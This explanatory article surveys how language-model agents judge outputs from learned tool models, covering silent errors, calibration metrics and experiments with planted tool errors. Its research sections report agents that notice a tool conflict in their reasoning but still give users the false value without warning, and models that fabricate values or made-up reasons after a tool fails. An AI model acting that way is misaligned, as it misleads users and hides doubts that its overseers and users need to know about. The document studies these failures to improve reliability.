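# Calibrating trust when one model calls another learned model as a tool

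## What changes when the tool is itself a learned model?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. At some steps it sends a request to other software, called a tool, and reads the reply. Tools include calculators, search engines, databases and programs that run code. Since about 2023 they have also included learned models, such as image classifiers, translators, predictors of protein structure and other language models. The *calling model* sends the request and uses the reply. A *tool model* is a learned model used as a tool, and a *deterministic tool* is a program that computes its output by fixed rules. Calibrating trust here means working out how far the calling model should rely on a tool model's output when that output is sometimes wrong and gives no sign of it.

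### One request, two tools

Suppose a gardener uploads a photograph of a spotted tomato leaf and asks an agent what disease it has, and how much fungicide to put in a 14-litre sprayer at 2.5 millilitres per litre. The calling model sends the text `14 * 2.5` to a calculator, which parses the expression, multiplies and returns 35. It sends the photograph to an image classifier. The classifier's network turns the pixels into one score for each disease on a fixed list, rescales the scores to add up to 1, and returns the highest-scoring disease, early blight, with its score of 0.91. The calling model then answers that the leaf has early blight and that the gardener should mix in 35 millilitres of fungicide.

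Both replies reached the calling model as a few characters of text, and neither came with a warning. But suppose the plant has no fungus and instead has a magnesium deficiency, which the classifier can't return because it isn't on its list. The scores must still add up to 1 across the listed diseases, so one of them scores highest, and the gardener gets an exact dose of a chemical that won't help. This is a *silent error*, a wrong output that is well formed and carries no error message.

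A calculator differs from a learned model because someone can write down what the calculator should do. Kästner (2025), in *Machine Learning in Production*, a textbook on building software around learned models, explains the difference in terms of specifications. For a function that computes tax deductions, a section of the tax code defines the right result for every valid input. Developers can test the function against that definition, and other developers can build on it without reading its code. Any wrong output for a valid input is a bug, which a developer can find and fix.

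Kästner's contrasting example is a function that should "return the text spoken within the audio file". This describes the function's purpose but doesn't specify the correct transcript of a mumbled sentence or how many errors are acceptable. People train models for such jobs because they cannot write the rules down. They can then measure the model's average accuracy on test data.

A tool's average accuracy on a test set can be much higher than its accuracy on the inputs a calling model sends it. Suppose a classifier is right on 98% of sharp photographs and 68% of blurred ones. On a test set with nine sharp photographs for every blurred one, it scores 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68% = 95%. A calling model that passes on pictures from a gardener with a scratched phone lens can expect 68% accuracy instead. This difference between the test inputs and the inputs in actual use is called *distribution shift*.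 Kästner's running example is a start-up that sells transcription. Its research models beat their rivals on test recordings, but the customers' audio was noisier. One customer complained that the model had transcribed medical diagnoses wrongly with high confidence, and another found the transcripts of speakers of African American vernacular barely intelligible.

Learned and conventional tools can both give repeatable results, so repeatability does not distinguish them. A classifier with frozen weights can return the same label for the same photograph a thousand times and be wrong every time.

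### Where an error gets in

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) sorts tool errors by source. The input may be wrong, as when a language model writes `15 x 58` for a calculator that requires `15 * 58`. The context may be incomplete, as when a household robot cannot plan a route to a mug because the mug is in a cupboard it has not opened. Or the tool may make a mistake even though the input and context are fine. In the paper's example, an object detector labels a tomato as an apple, and the program that plans the robot's movements then relies on the wrong label.

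They also give the idea a formal shape. Write *i* for the input, *c* for the context, *t* for the tool and *o* for its output, put a star on the ideal version of each, and let *d* measure how far the actual thing lies from the ideal one. Then

d(o, o\*) < ε  if  d(i, i\*) < ε_i  and  d(c, c\*) < ε_c  and  d(t, t\*) < ε_t.

The task determines the tolerance ε. An output error is critical only when it makes the final result worse, so a detector that mislabels bread does little harm when the robot is fetching a tomato. The condition is sufficient but, in practice, not quite necessary, since a classifier can still identify the right disease from a blurred photograph.

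For calculators and code interpreters, Sun and colleagues' catalogue of real tool errors lists only input errors, either bad syntax or well-formed input with the wrong content. The entry under "tool itself" is "NA". For search, the catalogue adds incomplete databases and irrelevant results. For vision models, it adds unknown, missed and invented objects, and wrong categories.

A faulty learned model seldom returns an error message, because an error message comes from a check, and a check needs a rule that the fault breaks. `15 x 58` breaks the calculator's grammar, so the parser stops and reports where. A wrong diagnosis of "early blight" breaks no rule, since the label is on the list and spelled correctly, and its score lies between 0 and 1. A proposed clarification to the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting language models to tools, describes the kinds of failure a tool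 can report in its result: a failed call to an outside service, an input that does not pass validation (such as a flight booking for a past date), or a breach of business logic. A confident wrong diagnosis fits none of these, and the software that returns it has no right answer to compare it with.

A wrong input can also fail to trigger an error message. If the calling model types `14 * 25` by mistake, the calculator returns 350, but the model can find the mistake by rereading its request. When the tool is at fault, the request contains no mistake to find, so the model has to rely on indirect cues. Sun and colleagues list a low confidence score, contradictions between tools, and different answers on repeated tries. A wrong answer is harder to detect when it has a high confidence score.

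The right remedy also depends on the source of the error. Rephrasing the query can fix a bad input, and further exploration can fill in missing context, but neither fixes a classifier that was never trained on magnesium deficiency. In that case, the calling model needs a different tool or several predictions to compare. The calling model therefore has to detect the error, identify its source, and choose a suitable repair. An explicit error message often provides enough information for all three steps. Without one, even detection is difficult. Sun and colleagues tested only detection and found that models tend to copy a broken calculator's output.

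### Where the contrast blurs

Learned tools make silent failure routine, but ordinary software has long had the same problem, so a tool isn't necessarily dependable just because it isn't learned. A currency converter can multiply correctly and still give a wrong amount because it uses yesterday's exchange rate. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) criticises two well-known benchmarks, ToolBench and AgentBench, for assuming clean, deterministic tools and so leaving out replies that go missing, arrive late or disagree with the actual state of the system. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), which studies agents that call file systems, databases and similar tools, between 6% and 26% of the runs with a tool fault ended in a confident fabrication, and the type of fault mattered more than the choice of model.

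Other tools combine fixed rules with learned models. A code executor runs programs by strict rules, but in an agent a language model usually wrote the program, so the output is only as good as the model's code. Search tools differ in whether they use a learned model. One early system searched Wikipedia with BM25, a fixed formula that scores passages by the query words they contain. Another, a few months later, used ColBERTv2, a learned retriever. Both appeared to the calling model simply as "Wikipedia search". *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that some current search tools also write an answer from the pages they find, so a mistake in a source or in the synthesis looks like any other search result.

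Fixed rules do not guarantee success either. Sun and colleagues list collisions and endless circling among the faults of path-planning algorithms, which contain no learned parts. Such a planner can follow its rules exactly and still fail, because the rules are a heuristic and don't specify what it takes to cross a cluttered kitchen. A calling model would benefit from information about which parts of any tool's answer follow from rules that define correctness, and which parts rest on training, somebody's data or a rule of thumb.

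### How models came to call models

Language models have called other learned models as tools for nearly as long as they have used tools. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) taught GPT-J, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters, to call five tools. Two of these were language models themselves: Atlas, which answered factual questions, and NLLB, which translated into English. The translator relied on yet another learned model, a classifier that guessed the source language. The other three tools were a calendar, a BM25 search and a calculator that rounded to two decimal places. Even this rounding can cause errors. The calculator gives 400 ÷ 1400 as 0.29, and a model that multiplies 0.29 by 1400 gets 406 instead of 400.

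The training method bears on trust, because it contained a test of whether a tool's answer was worth having. GPT-J first inserted candidate calls into ordinary text, and the researchers' software executed them. The software then compared how well GPT-J predicted the words that followed in two conditions: with the call and its result in view, and without the result. Write L⁺ for the prediction loss with the result and L⁻ for the lower of two losses, one with no call at all and one with the call but no result. A call survived only if

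L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold that the researchers set for each tool. GPT-J then trained on the text with the surviving calls in place. A wrong answer from Atlas would usually make the following words harder to predict, so the filter would drop it. But the filter needs the true continuation of the text, which exists only in training. In use, the model wrote a call, the software paused it and pasted in the reply, and the model carried on writing, with no separate step for accepting or rejecting what had come back. On a test of completing factual statements, the trained model put its question to Atlas in 98.1% of cases.

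A month later, *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) connected ChatGPT to the models on Hugging Face, a public library where developers share them. ChatGPT broke a user's request into subtasks, chose a model for each, and combined the models' results into a reply. To narrow the choice, the system kept the models whose task type fitted, ranked them by number of downloads, and showed ChatGPT the descriptions of the top few. Shen and colleagues note in a footnote that downloads reflect a model's popularity and quality "to some extent". ChatGPT chose using only the download counts, the descriptions and some metadata, none of which concerned the particular input. By July, *GEAR* (2023), the system with the learned Wikipedia retriever, was using ChatGPT itself as a question-answering tool for other language models.

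Developers now routinely have one model call another as a tool. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs*, a current developer guide, describes a pattern named "agents as tools", in which a manager agent keeps control of the final reply and calls specialists for bounded jobs such as summarisation or classification. According to Microsoft's *agents as tools*, the outer agent decides when to call an inner agent just as it does for any other tool. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a call to a subagent appears in the transcript as a tool call.

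Two features of today's subagents make trust harder to calibrate than it was with an image classifier. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that a subagent reads in a separate context and returns only a summary. This saves space in the main conversation by keeping out search results, logs and file contents, but the calling model would need that evidence to check the summary. The same page recommends cheaper models for some subagents to control costs, so a calling model that delegates to one may well be relying on a model less capable than itself. Shen and colleagues, by contrast, had ChatGPT call specialist models because those models were better at their own tasks than ChatGPT was.

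The interface does little to distinguish these cases. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies that each tool has a name and metadata describing its schema, the form that data must take. A calculator and a language model can both satisfy a schema, but the language model's output may still be made up.

### Judging a confidence score

Even when a tool model cannot guarantee a right answer, it can report how likely its answer is to be right. The calling model needs to get that estimate from outside. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) counts tools and environments as a separate source of uncertainty that a model cannot estimate by examining itself. The survey also collects the standard ways to evaluate reported confidence.

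*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Let *c* be the confidence, and let *Y* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then *c* is calibrated if Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p for every value p that *c* takes. For example, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right.

*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, measures how far a model is from this ideal. Answers are grouped into bins by confidence, and ECE is the average gap between each bin's average confidence and its share of right answers, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. The best possible score is zero.

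The *Brier score* is the mean of (c − Y)² over all answers, and lower is better. A forecaster minimises its expected Brier score only by reporting its true probability.

*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the confidence values, not their size. It is the probability that a random right answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong answer, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance.

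Suppose three classifiers label the same ten leaves. All three get the same seven right and the same three wrong, and they differ only in the confidence they assign to their labels.

| Classifier | Confidence it reports | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on all ten | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| B | 100% on five (all right), 40% on the other five (two right) | 0 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| C | 99% on the seven right, 95% on the three wrong | 0.29 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

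Classifier A is perfectly calibrated because it reports 70% for every label and is right 70% of the time. But its scores can't help decide which three labels to doubt. Right and wrong answers all get the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. Its Brier score is (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21. Lin and colleagues make the general point that a constant score equal to the overall accuracy is always calibrated but carries no information about any single answer.

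Classifier B is also calibrated, and a calling model can use it. There are 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. B ranks 15 of them correctly and ties on 6, which gives 18/21, or 0.86, when each tie counts as half. If the calling model sends the five 40% labels to a plant pathologist, it catches all three mistakes and wastes two consultations.

Classifier C is the worst calibrated of the three, but its confidence scores best separate correct answers from wrong ones. A calling model that treats 95% as the true chance of being correct will spray the wrong chemical on three plants. One that has learned from past cases to treat anything under 97% as unreliable will catch all three errors without flagging any correct answers.

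The Brier score depends on both properties, and a decomposition that Lin and colleagues credit to Murphy separates them. The score equals a miscalibration term, minus a term for how well the confidence levels separate easy cases from hard ones, plus a term that depends only on overall accuracy (here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21). For A that is 0 − 0 + 0.21, for B it is 0 − 0.09 + 0.21, and for C it is 0.27 − 0.21 + 0.21. ECE measures only miscalibration, and does so imperfectly because its value depends on the bins. For C, ECE is 0.292 when the two confidence levels are in separate bins and 0.278 when a single bin covers 90% to 100%. Lin and colleagues note that such choices can change which of two methods scores better.

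In practice, confidence scores often barely separate successes from failures. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, ran GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 through customer-service tasks and tested whether the agent's uncertainty, taken from its word probabilities or its stated confidence, predicted which runs would succeed. The AUROC values ranged from 0.47 to 0.69. On one set of tasks, Kimi-K2.5 succeeded 96.5% of the time, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.58. An agent that reported 96.5% confidence on every one of those runs would have been perfectly calibrated but would have identified none of the failures. These scores are for whole runs by somewhat dated models, so they do not carry over directly to a single tool's answer, but a tool's scores can also be well calibrated without showing which answers are wrong.

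### Trust and reliance

The calling model can use a good score to set its *trust*, which is a belief about reliability, for instance that the classifier's label is 70% likely to be right. *Reliance* is a separate decision to act on the output, for instance by putting the label in its answer or ordering the fungicide. Accepting a tool's wrong answers is *over-reliance*, and rejecting its right ones is *under-reliance*.

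How much current agents rely on a tool often doesn't match how much they trust it. Yang and colleagues read the reasoning that agents wrote before answering, in runs where a tool had returned false content. Some agents questioned the tool's reply in their reasoning, and even stated the correct value, but then gave the user the false one without a warning.

Trust and reliance can also differ for good reasons. A label that is 40% likely to be right is good enough for choosing which page on leaf diseases to read first, while even 95% may be too low to justify pulling up a whole crop. How much reliance a given level of trust justifies depends on the harm a mistake would do and on the calling model's other options. An experimenter therefore has to measure trust and reliance separately. Asking the calling model for a probability measures trust, and changing the tool's reply to see whether the final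 answer changes measures reliance.

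## Do calling models notice when a tool's answer is wrong?

In most experiments on this question, researchers replace a tool's correct reply with a wrong one and track how the wrong answer affects the calling model's work. Because they introduced the error, they know which runs contain one and can compare those runs with others in which the tool was right.

### A broken calculator

Sun and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2024, using a calculator. They gave five language models 300 problems such as 9 × (20 + 7), with numbers up to 20 in the easy ones and up to 1,000 in the hard ones. Each model attempted the problems alone, under three prompts, and then with a calculator's result in view. When the calculator was broken, its result had one digit changed (21 instead of 25), digits added or removed (205), or the sign flipped (−25). The table gives the percentage of problems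 that each model got right.

| Model | Alone (best prompt) | With a correct calculator | With a broken calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85.3 | 98.7 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4 | 89.7 | 97.7 | 76.0 |
| Command-R | 63.3 | 86.3 | 16.0 |
| Command-R+ | 77.3 | 93.7 | 56.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 90.3 | 98.3 | 83.7 |

All five models did worse with the broken calculator than with none. When they copied the wrong number, they tended to invent a justification for it. Part of the gap comes from the prompts, since the first column uses each model's best prompt. But when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning in both conditions, GPT-3.5 fell from 80% without a calculator to 46% with the broken one.

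Sun and colleagues closed most of that gap by adding two sentences to the prompt, saying that the tool can be wrong and asking the model to verify its output. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 46% to 81%, about what it scored without the tool. So it could already solve the problems, but it mostly didn't check the calculator until prompted. Command-R, the weakest of the five models, rose only from 29% to 42%.

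The models did better when their only job was to accept or reject the calculator's output. With no disclaimer and an even mix of right and wrong results, GPT-3.5 judged 79% correctly and GPT-4 judged 92%. Errors that changed more characters were easier to catch, while the numerical size of an error mattered much less. The models rejected wrong results much less often once the correct answer passed a million. In this task, the disclaimer made the two smaller models reject many correct results.

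Sun and colleagues then tested the models on errors they had not planted, taken from a simulated household robot that used a learned object detector and an action planner that followed a fixed heuristic. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro saw the robot's camera image and one tool's output, and had to accept or reject the output. On F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-4o scored at best 69 for the detector and 60 for the planner, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored at best 67 and 65. Here the models were often too suspicious. They rejected many outputs whose mistakes did not affect the robot's task, and even many detector outputs that contained no mistakes. The test was small, with 214 detector outputs and 490 planner outputs, and asking a model to judge a tool's output may itself encourage doubt.

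### Planted errors in search, sub-agents and code

In September 2026 Yang and colleagues extended the sabotage approach to agents that write their own requests. They tested 14 models on three tools, with a different task for each.

In the web search task, the agent had to answer 418 factual questions. It wrote its own queries, a real search engine returned up to five results, and an editing model rewrote those results to support a plausible but wrong answer. For example, an agent searching for the name of Germany's chancellor read results that named Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor.

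The sub-agent's task was to summarise three papers or novels. It returned five sentences on each, with one false headline claim. Its summary of *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the Transformer, described a design based on convolution instead of attention.

In the code executor task, the agent had to evaluate one arithmetic expression. Its code ran properly, but the researchers' software then scaled every number in the output up or down by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and flipped the sign in half of the problems.

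The adoption rate is the share of cases in which the planted error reached the agent's final answer. A high rate is not necessarily a fault, since people give agents search tools to find things the model doesn't know. Yang and colleagues therefore also report the override rate, the adoption rate on questions that the model answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three tries. The figures below are averages over the 14 models.

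| Tool | Task | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Factual questions | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | Document summaries | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | Arithmetic | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Deferring to search can be sensible when a model's memory may be out of date, such as on who holds an office, but the override rate for search was 53.9% even on questions whose answers never change. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after being given the edited results.

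Adoption rates varied widely between models. With the code executor, Muse Glimmer 30B adopted 4.9% of the errors and GPT-5.4-nano adopted 60.4%, even though it could solve 93.6% of the problems without running any code. No model resisted errors from all three tools. Muse Glimmer, for example, adopted 67.7% of the search tool's errors.

Agents also adopted wrong answers less often when they were implausible. When the planted search answer came from an unrelated question, so that the results might name "11" as the German chancellor, adoption fell from 68.0% to 12.6%. About one run in eight still ended with an answer that was often the wrong kind of thing. In arithmetic, agents adopted 56.3% of the errors that kept the sign and 14.7% of those that flipped it.

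Yang and colleagues also ran four larger models on 90 of the search questions. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 had adoption rates between 48.9% and 59.3%, and override rates between 33.3% and 40.0%. They overrode correct answers less often than the 14 models did on average, but the sample is too small to say by how much. For example, the 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate is 13.6% to 54.5%. The labs have since released stronger models.

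The table doesn't establish that search is the most dangerous tool, or rank the others, because the tasks and the planted errors differ as well as the tools. A wrong chancellor is the whole answer to a question, whereas a false claim in a five-sentence summary may drop out when the agent condenses it. The code executor's average depends on how many errors flipped the sign. The order also depends on the measure, since sub-agents come second on adoption but last on override.

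Changing the task can also affect the adoption and override rates more than changing the tool. In a follow-up with seven models, the sub-agent read a long document and reported on it, and the agent then answered a multiple-choice question about the document without seeing it. The agents answered 99.2% of the questions correctly when the reports were correct. When one decisive sentence in the report was false, the adoption rate was 94.7%, compared with 40.1% for the sub-agent in the main test, and the override rate was 91.9%, compared with 26.8%.

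That 91.9% is less damning than it sounds, because many of the answers the agents "already knew" were probably lucky guesses. Without a report, they scored 40.3% on questions with four options, where blind guessing would score 25%. It's reasonable to abandon a guess after reading a report by a sub-agent that has seen the document. The adoption rate is more useful because it shows that when the calling model cannot see the evidence, a single false sentence from a sub-agent almost always determines the answer.

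### Noticing a problem and passing it on

Yang and colleagues also gave six of the models the same false content either as the result of a tool call or as a statement from the user in the prompt. The source made little difference for search results and summaries. For arithmetic, the models adopted 40.2% of the wrong numbers when they came from the code executor, but only 1.8% when they came from the user.

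So the models could detect that the numbers were wrong. It is harder to say why they didn't act on this in the tool condition, because more than the label changed. The tool prompt told the agent to use the executor, while the user prompt offered no executor. The planted scaling factor also stayed the same for each problem, so an agent that reran its code got the same wrong number, which would have seemed to confirm the first result.

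The agents' written reasoning is consistent with this. Yang and colleagues examined the arithmetic runs in which two Qwen3 models with visible reasoning gave the planted answer. The smaller model mentioned a conflict with the tool's output in 87.9% of these runs, and the larger one in 96.0%. Their reasoning contained the correct value in 73.0% and 64.2% of the runs, respectively. The conflict rates are somewhat inflated because complaints about rounding or formatting counted as conflicts. The two GPT models mentioned conflicts far less often, but OpenAI's interface returns only summaries of their reasoning, so their rates aren't comparable with those of the Qwen3 models.

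The models rarely told users about these doubts. Across search and arithmetic, 4.2% of the final answers that contained a planted error included a warning about the tool. Muse Glimmer produced most of those warnings, and without it the figure is 1.5%.

For three models with public weights, Yang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the internal activations just after the first reply from the code executor. The classifier separated correct replies from corrupted ones almost perfectly, with AUROC values between 0.993 and 1.000. The activations therefore contained information about the error, but this doesn't show that the models used it or that the classifier would work on other kinds of error.

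### Errors with and without a message

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) reports 1,920 trials on 24 multi-step tasks, which give an agent more to keep track of than a single arithmetic problem does. The tasks took place in simulated environments such as a file system, a trading platform and a travel-booking service. Each trial had at most one fault, of one of four types. Timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters produced explicit error messages. With the fourth type, the call succeeded, but the software silently shifted a number by 20% to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field.

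A judge model then read the call, the reply and what the agent wrote next, and labeled whether the agent had treated the reply as a problem. The judge was not told whether there had been a fault. Its labels matched a human coder's on 85.9% of the trials both had coded.

Agents treated the reply as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit failure, 58.8% of those with a silent one, and 26.8% of fault-free trials in which the call had succeeded. The rates for the three kinds of explicit failure were within a percentage point of one another. These failures need quite different repairs, but all three produce an error message.

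The fault-free figure matters because some of the apparent detections must be false alarms that happened to coincide with a real fault. Suppose that agents raise false alarms at the same rate everywhere, and let *d* be the share of silent errors that they really detect. Then

0.588 = d + (1 − d) × 0.268,

which gives d = 0.44. The same calculation gives 0.88 for explicit failures. On this rough estimate, agents really detect fewer than half of the silent errors.

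After a silent error, agents left the environment in the same final state as a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, close to the 63.3% rate at which two fault-free runs of the same task matched each other. But this measure leaves out much of the harm. If an agent reads a wrong account balance and reports it to the user, the user is misinformed even though the simulated bank's final state is correct.

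Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, measured success on tasks where each step needs the output of earlier ones, and found much greater damage. Their benchmark includes explicit and silent versions of temporary faults that a retry fixes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77.0% of the tasks without faults, 49.0% with a temporary explicit fault and 5.75% with a temporary silent one. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 71.25%, 59.75% and 6.75%. The remedy was the same in both versions, so the agents seem to have failed mainly because they got no signal to retry. A prompt that warned of tool failures raised success under the temporary silent fault to 27.75% for Claude and 43.25% for Gemini.

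Kraishan instructed one model pair to check briefly, after every call, whether the result was as expected, but this did not improve detection of silent errors, which went from 60.6% to 59.6%. (In Yang and colleagues' tests, instructions to verify lowered adoption modestly.) Sun and colleagues' disclaimer had worked much better on the broken calculator. Kraishan suggests that the setting explains the difference, because a model judging one output on request doesn't also have a plan to carry forward.

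Kraishan compared three models that reason at length before they act with instruct models from the same families, which skip that step. The reasoning models treated faults as problems less often, by 9.3 percentage points, but changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points. The two groups recovered about equally often. Much of the first difference comes from the Qwen pair, where the gap was 16.6 points. The gap in the DeepSeek pair was small and not statistically significant.

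Yang and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. With all three tools, the reasoning version of Qwen3 adopted fewer plausible errors than the instruct version at both model sizes they tested. For search, the smaller model's adoption rate was 81.9% in the instruct version and 63.1% in the reasoning version. The two studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. Yang and colleagues look at the final answer, whereas Kraishan looks at what the agent writes straight after the fault, so an agent that notices a fault but writes nothing about it counts as having missed it. Three model pairs are too few to settle whether reasoning helps in general.

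Models sometimes make things up even when a tool explicitly fails. Sethi and Kenzhebayev (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, forced models to call tools that visibly returned nothing usable. In 14.10% of responses, the model either stated a value the tool had not supplied or declined and gave a made-up reason.

### Ignoring a tool that is right

Calling models also make the opposite mistake of rejecting a tool's correct answer. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied open models trained to mix written reasoning with Python code on hard mathematics problems. In one problem, a model had to find the square of the shortest distance from the origin to the curve y = x²/2 − 9. Its code returned the correct answer, 17, but its written reasoning had arrived at 18, and the model gave that as its answer.

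Xu and colleagues used a language model to audit more than 32,000 solutions. In 40% to 60% of the wrong ones, the solving model's reasoning contradicted the result of its code, and in over half of these conflicts the solving model kept to its reasoning. Wrong answers in which the code was right and the solving model ignored it made up at least 15% of the errors for every combination of four models and four sets of problems.

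That figure is a share of errors. If a model gets 60% of its problems right, 15% of its errors is 6% of all the problems it attempts. The audit also counts only wrong answers, so it leaves out cases in which the model was right to overrule its code. It shows that under-reliance is common enough to be worth fixing, but it doesn't show that these models distrust their tools too much overall.

The proposed fix, Adaptive Tool Trust Calibration, uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens (short pieces of text) of its own code. When the model calls the executor, the software pauses it and takes the highest probability that the model gave to any token at each position in the code. It then computes the geometric mean of these values,

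C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

For three tokens at 0.99, 0.98 and 0.90, C is about 0.956. If C is at least 0.96, the software inserts a sentence in the model's own voice saying that the model is confident in the code and should believe the result. Otherwise, as in this example, it inserts one saying that the model should improve the code or reconsider its reasoning.

This raised average accuracy across five sets of problems by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on the model. ReTool-32B gained the most, rising from 61.7% to 69.2%. Any threshold between 0.93 and 0.98 worked about equally well. Accuracy fell when the threshold was so low that the model always trusted its code or so high that it never did.

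The method suits a code executor because a wrong result almost always comes from the code the calling model wrote, and the model's confidence in that code is a reasonable clue to whether the result is right. It would help little with an image classifier, where the request is just a photograph. The calling model can be sure it sent the right photograph even when the classifier gets the disease wrong. Xu and colleagues tested only code executors, with models of up to 32 billion parameters.

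These results are consistent with the high adoption rates in Yang and colleagues' arithmetic test. In that test, the code was usually right and the experimenters had corrupted its output, whereas here the output was right but conflicted with a long chain of mistaken reasoning. A model that is poor at telling good tool results from bad ones could easily both accept wrong results and reject correct ones. Making it more suspicious of all tool results would help with the first problem but worsen the second, as happened when the disclaimer led Sun and colleagues' smaller models to reject correct results.

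### From planted errors to natural ones

Planting an error in a tool's reply is a good way to test whether the reply causes a change in the calling model's answer, since nothing else differs between the two runs. But the calling model may accept planted errors much more or less often than mistakes that a learned tool makes by itself.

In one respect, planted errors probably make calling models look better at noticing wrong answers than they are. Experimenters plant errors in easy and hard questions alike, but a learned tool tends to fail on hard inputs. In Yang and colleagues' arithmetic test, agents adopted 13.0% of the errors in additions and 57.1% of those in logarithms. The leaf classifier is most likely to be wrong about a blurred photograph, which also gives a calling model that looks at it the least evidence for checking the answer.

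Persistent errors can also do more harm than a single early one. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, gave Qwen2.5-7B questions that take several searches to answer, and scored the overlap between its answers and the correct ones. It scored 44.8 with accurate search results, 22.3 with no information from the tool, and 9.5 when every search returned plausible but wrong passages. When only an early result was misleading and later searches worked normally, it scored 39.1. Real web searches usually return some correct pages among the wrong ones, so an experiment that edits all the relevant results is harsher than ordinary use. But a classifier with frozen weights repeats its mistakes, so a persistent planted error is realistic for that kind of tool.

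An adoption rate also leaves out how often the tool is wrong. Suppose a tool is wrong on 5 of every 100 requests and the calling model adopts 68% of its errors. Then 3.4 of every 100 final answers contain one of the tool's errors. A more suspicious model that adopts 40% would pass on 2, so it would gain at most 1.4 correct answers. If its suspicion also led it to replace more than 1.4 of the tool's 95 correct replies with wrong answers, it would be less accurate than the trusting model.

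The best way around these problems is to use a real learned tool, which makes its own mistakes. Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, did this with a graph neural network, which classifies an item partly from the items linked to it. The network sorted research papers into 40 subject areas using the citations between them. The agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B, could request a label and a confidence score from the network. In a separate call, it could request an anomaly score meant to flag labels likely to be wrong.

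Wang and Vemuri divided the papers into three groups by how many of a paper's neighbours in the citation network shared its subject. The neural network labelled 30%, 44% and 71% of the papers in these groups correctly, and the agent's final answer matched the neural network's label in 97.6%, 97.6% and 99.2% of cases. In the first group, the neural network was wrong on 70% of the papers but the agent disagreed with it on only 2.4%, so the agent repeated at least 96% of the neural network's errors. In 83% of cases the agent made a single call, for the label, and never looked at the anomaly score.

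This is higher than any of the average adoption rates for planted errors in Yang and colleagues' main test. But the prompt included an instruction to consult the tools, and the models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters. Following the network was also a better policy than ignoring it, because the agent alone was right on only 16%, 20% and 42% of the papers. Like a medical imaging model, a graph network is a specialized model whose answers the agent can't easily work out for itself.

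Wang and Vemuri also estimated how much the agent could have gained from better judgement. For each paper, they took the best of three answers: the agent's answer with the network, its answer alone, and its answer with a tool that looked up the subjects of neighbouring papers. Always picking the best would have added 12 to 22 percentage points. The agent could not have achieved all of that gain, because the lookup tool was only available in a separate run of the experiment. When they tried to predict which answer to pick from cues available at the time, including the network's confidence and the number of neighbours, they recovered at most about a third of the gain. The agent may have had no way to distinguish many of the network's errors from its correct answers.

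## What does a tool model's confidence score tell the caller?

Wang and Vemuri's agent could get a confidence score with each label from the graph network, but the score revealed only some of the errors. How much a score can reveal depends on where it comes from, because "confidence" can mean several different quantities. The table lists the main ones and what each requires.

| Signal | What it is | What it requires |
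|---|---|---|
| Class probability | The share a classifier gives its top label | A tool that returns its scores |
| Token probability | The probability a language model gave to the words it wrote | A tool that returns these probabilities |
| Stated confidence | A number the language model writes when asked | Text only |
| Agreement among samples | How often repeated answers mean the same thing | Text only, but perhaps ten calls |
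| Ensemble spread | How much several separately trained copies disagree | A developer who trains and runs every copy |
| Conformal set | A list of labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate | Scores, plus labelled examples like the inputs to come |

### Class probabilities and temperature

A classifier's last layer produces one number for each label, called a logit. A formula called the softmax turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

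p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

The *temperature* T is normally 1. Suppose the leaf classifier has three labels, and its logits for the gardener's photograph are 5 for early blight, 2.5 for septoria leaf spot and 1 for late blight. The probabilities are then 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02.

The formula doesn't ensure that labels with a score of 0.91 are right 91% of the time. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that the deep networks of the time were much more confident than accurate. Their partial explanation was that a network that already classifies almost all its training examples correctly can still reduce its training loss by raising its confidence, so training pushes confidence up after accuracy has stopped improving.

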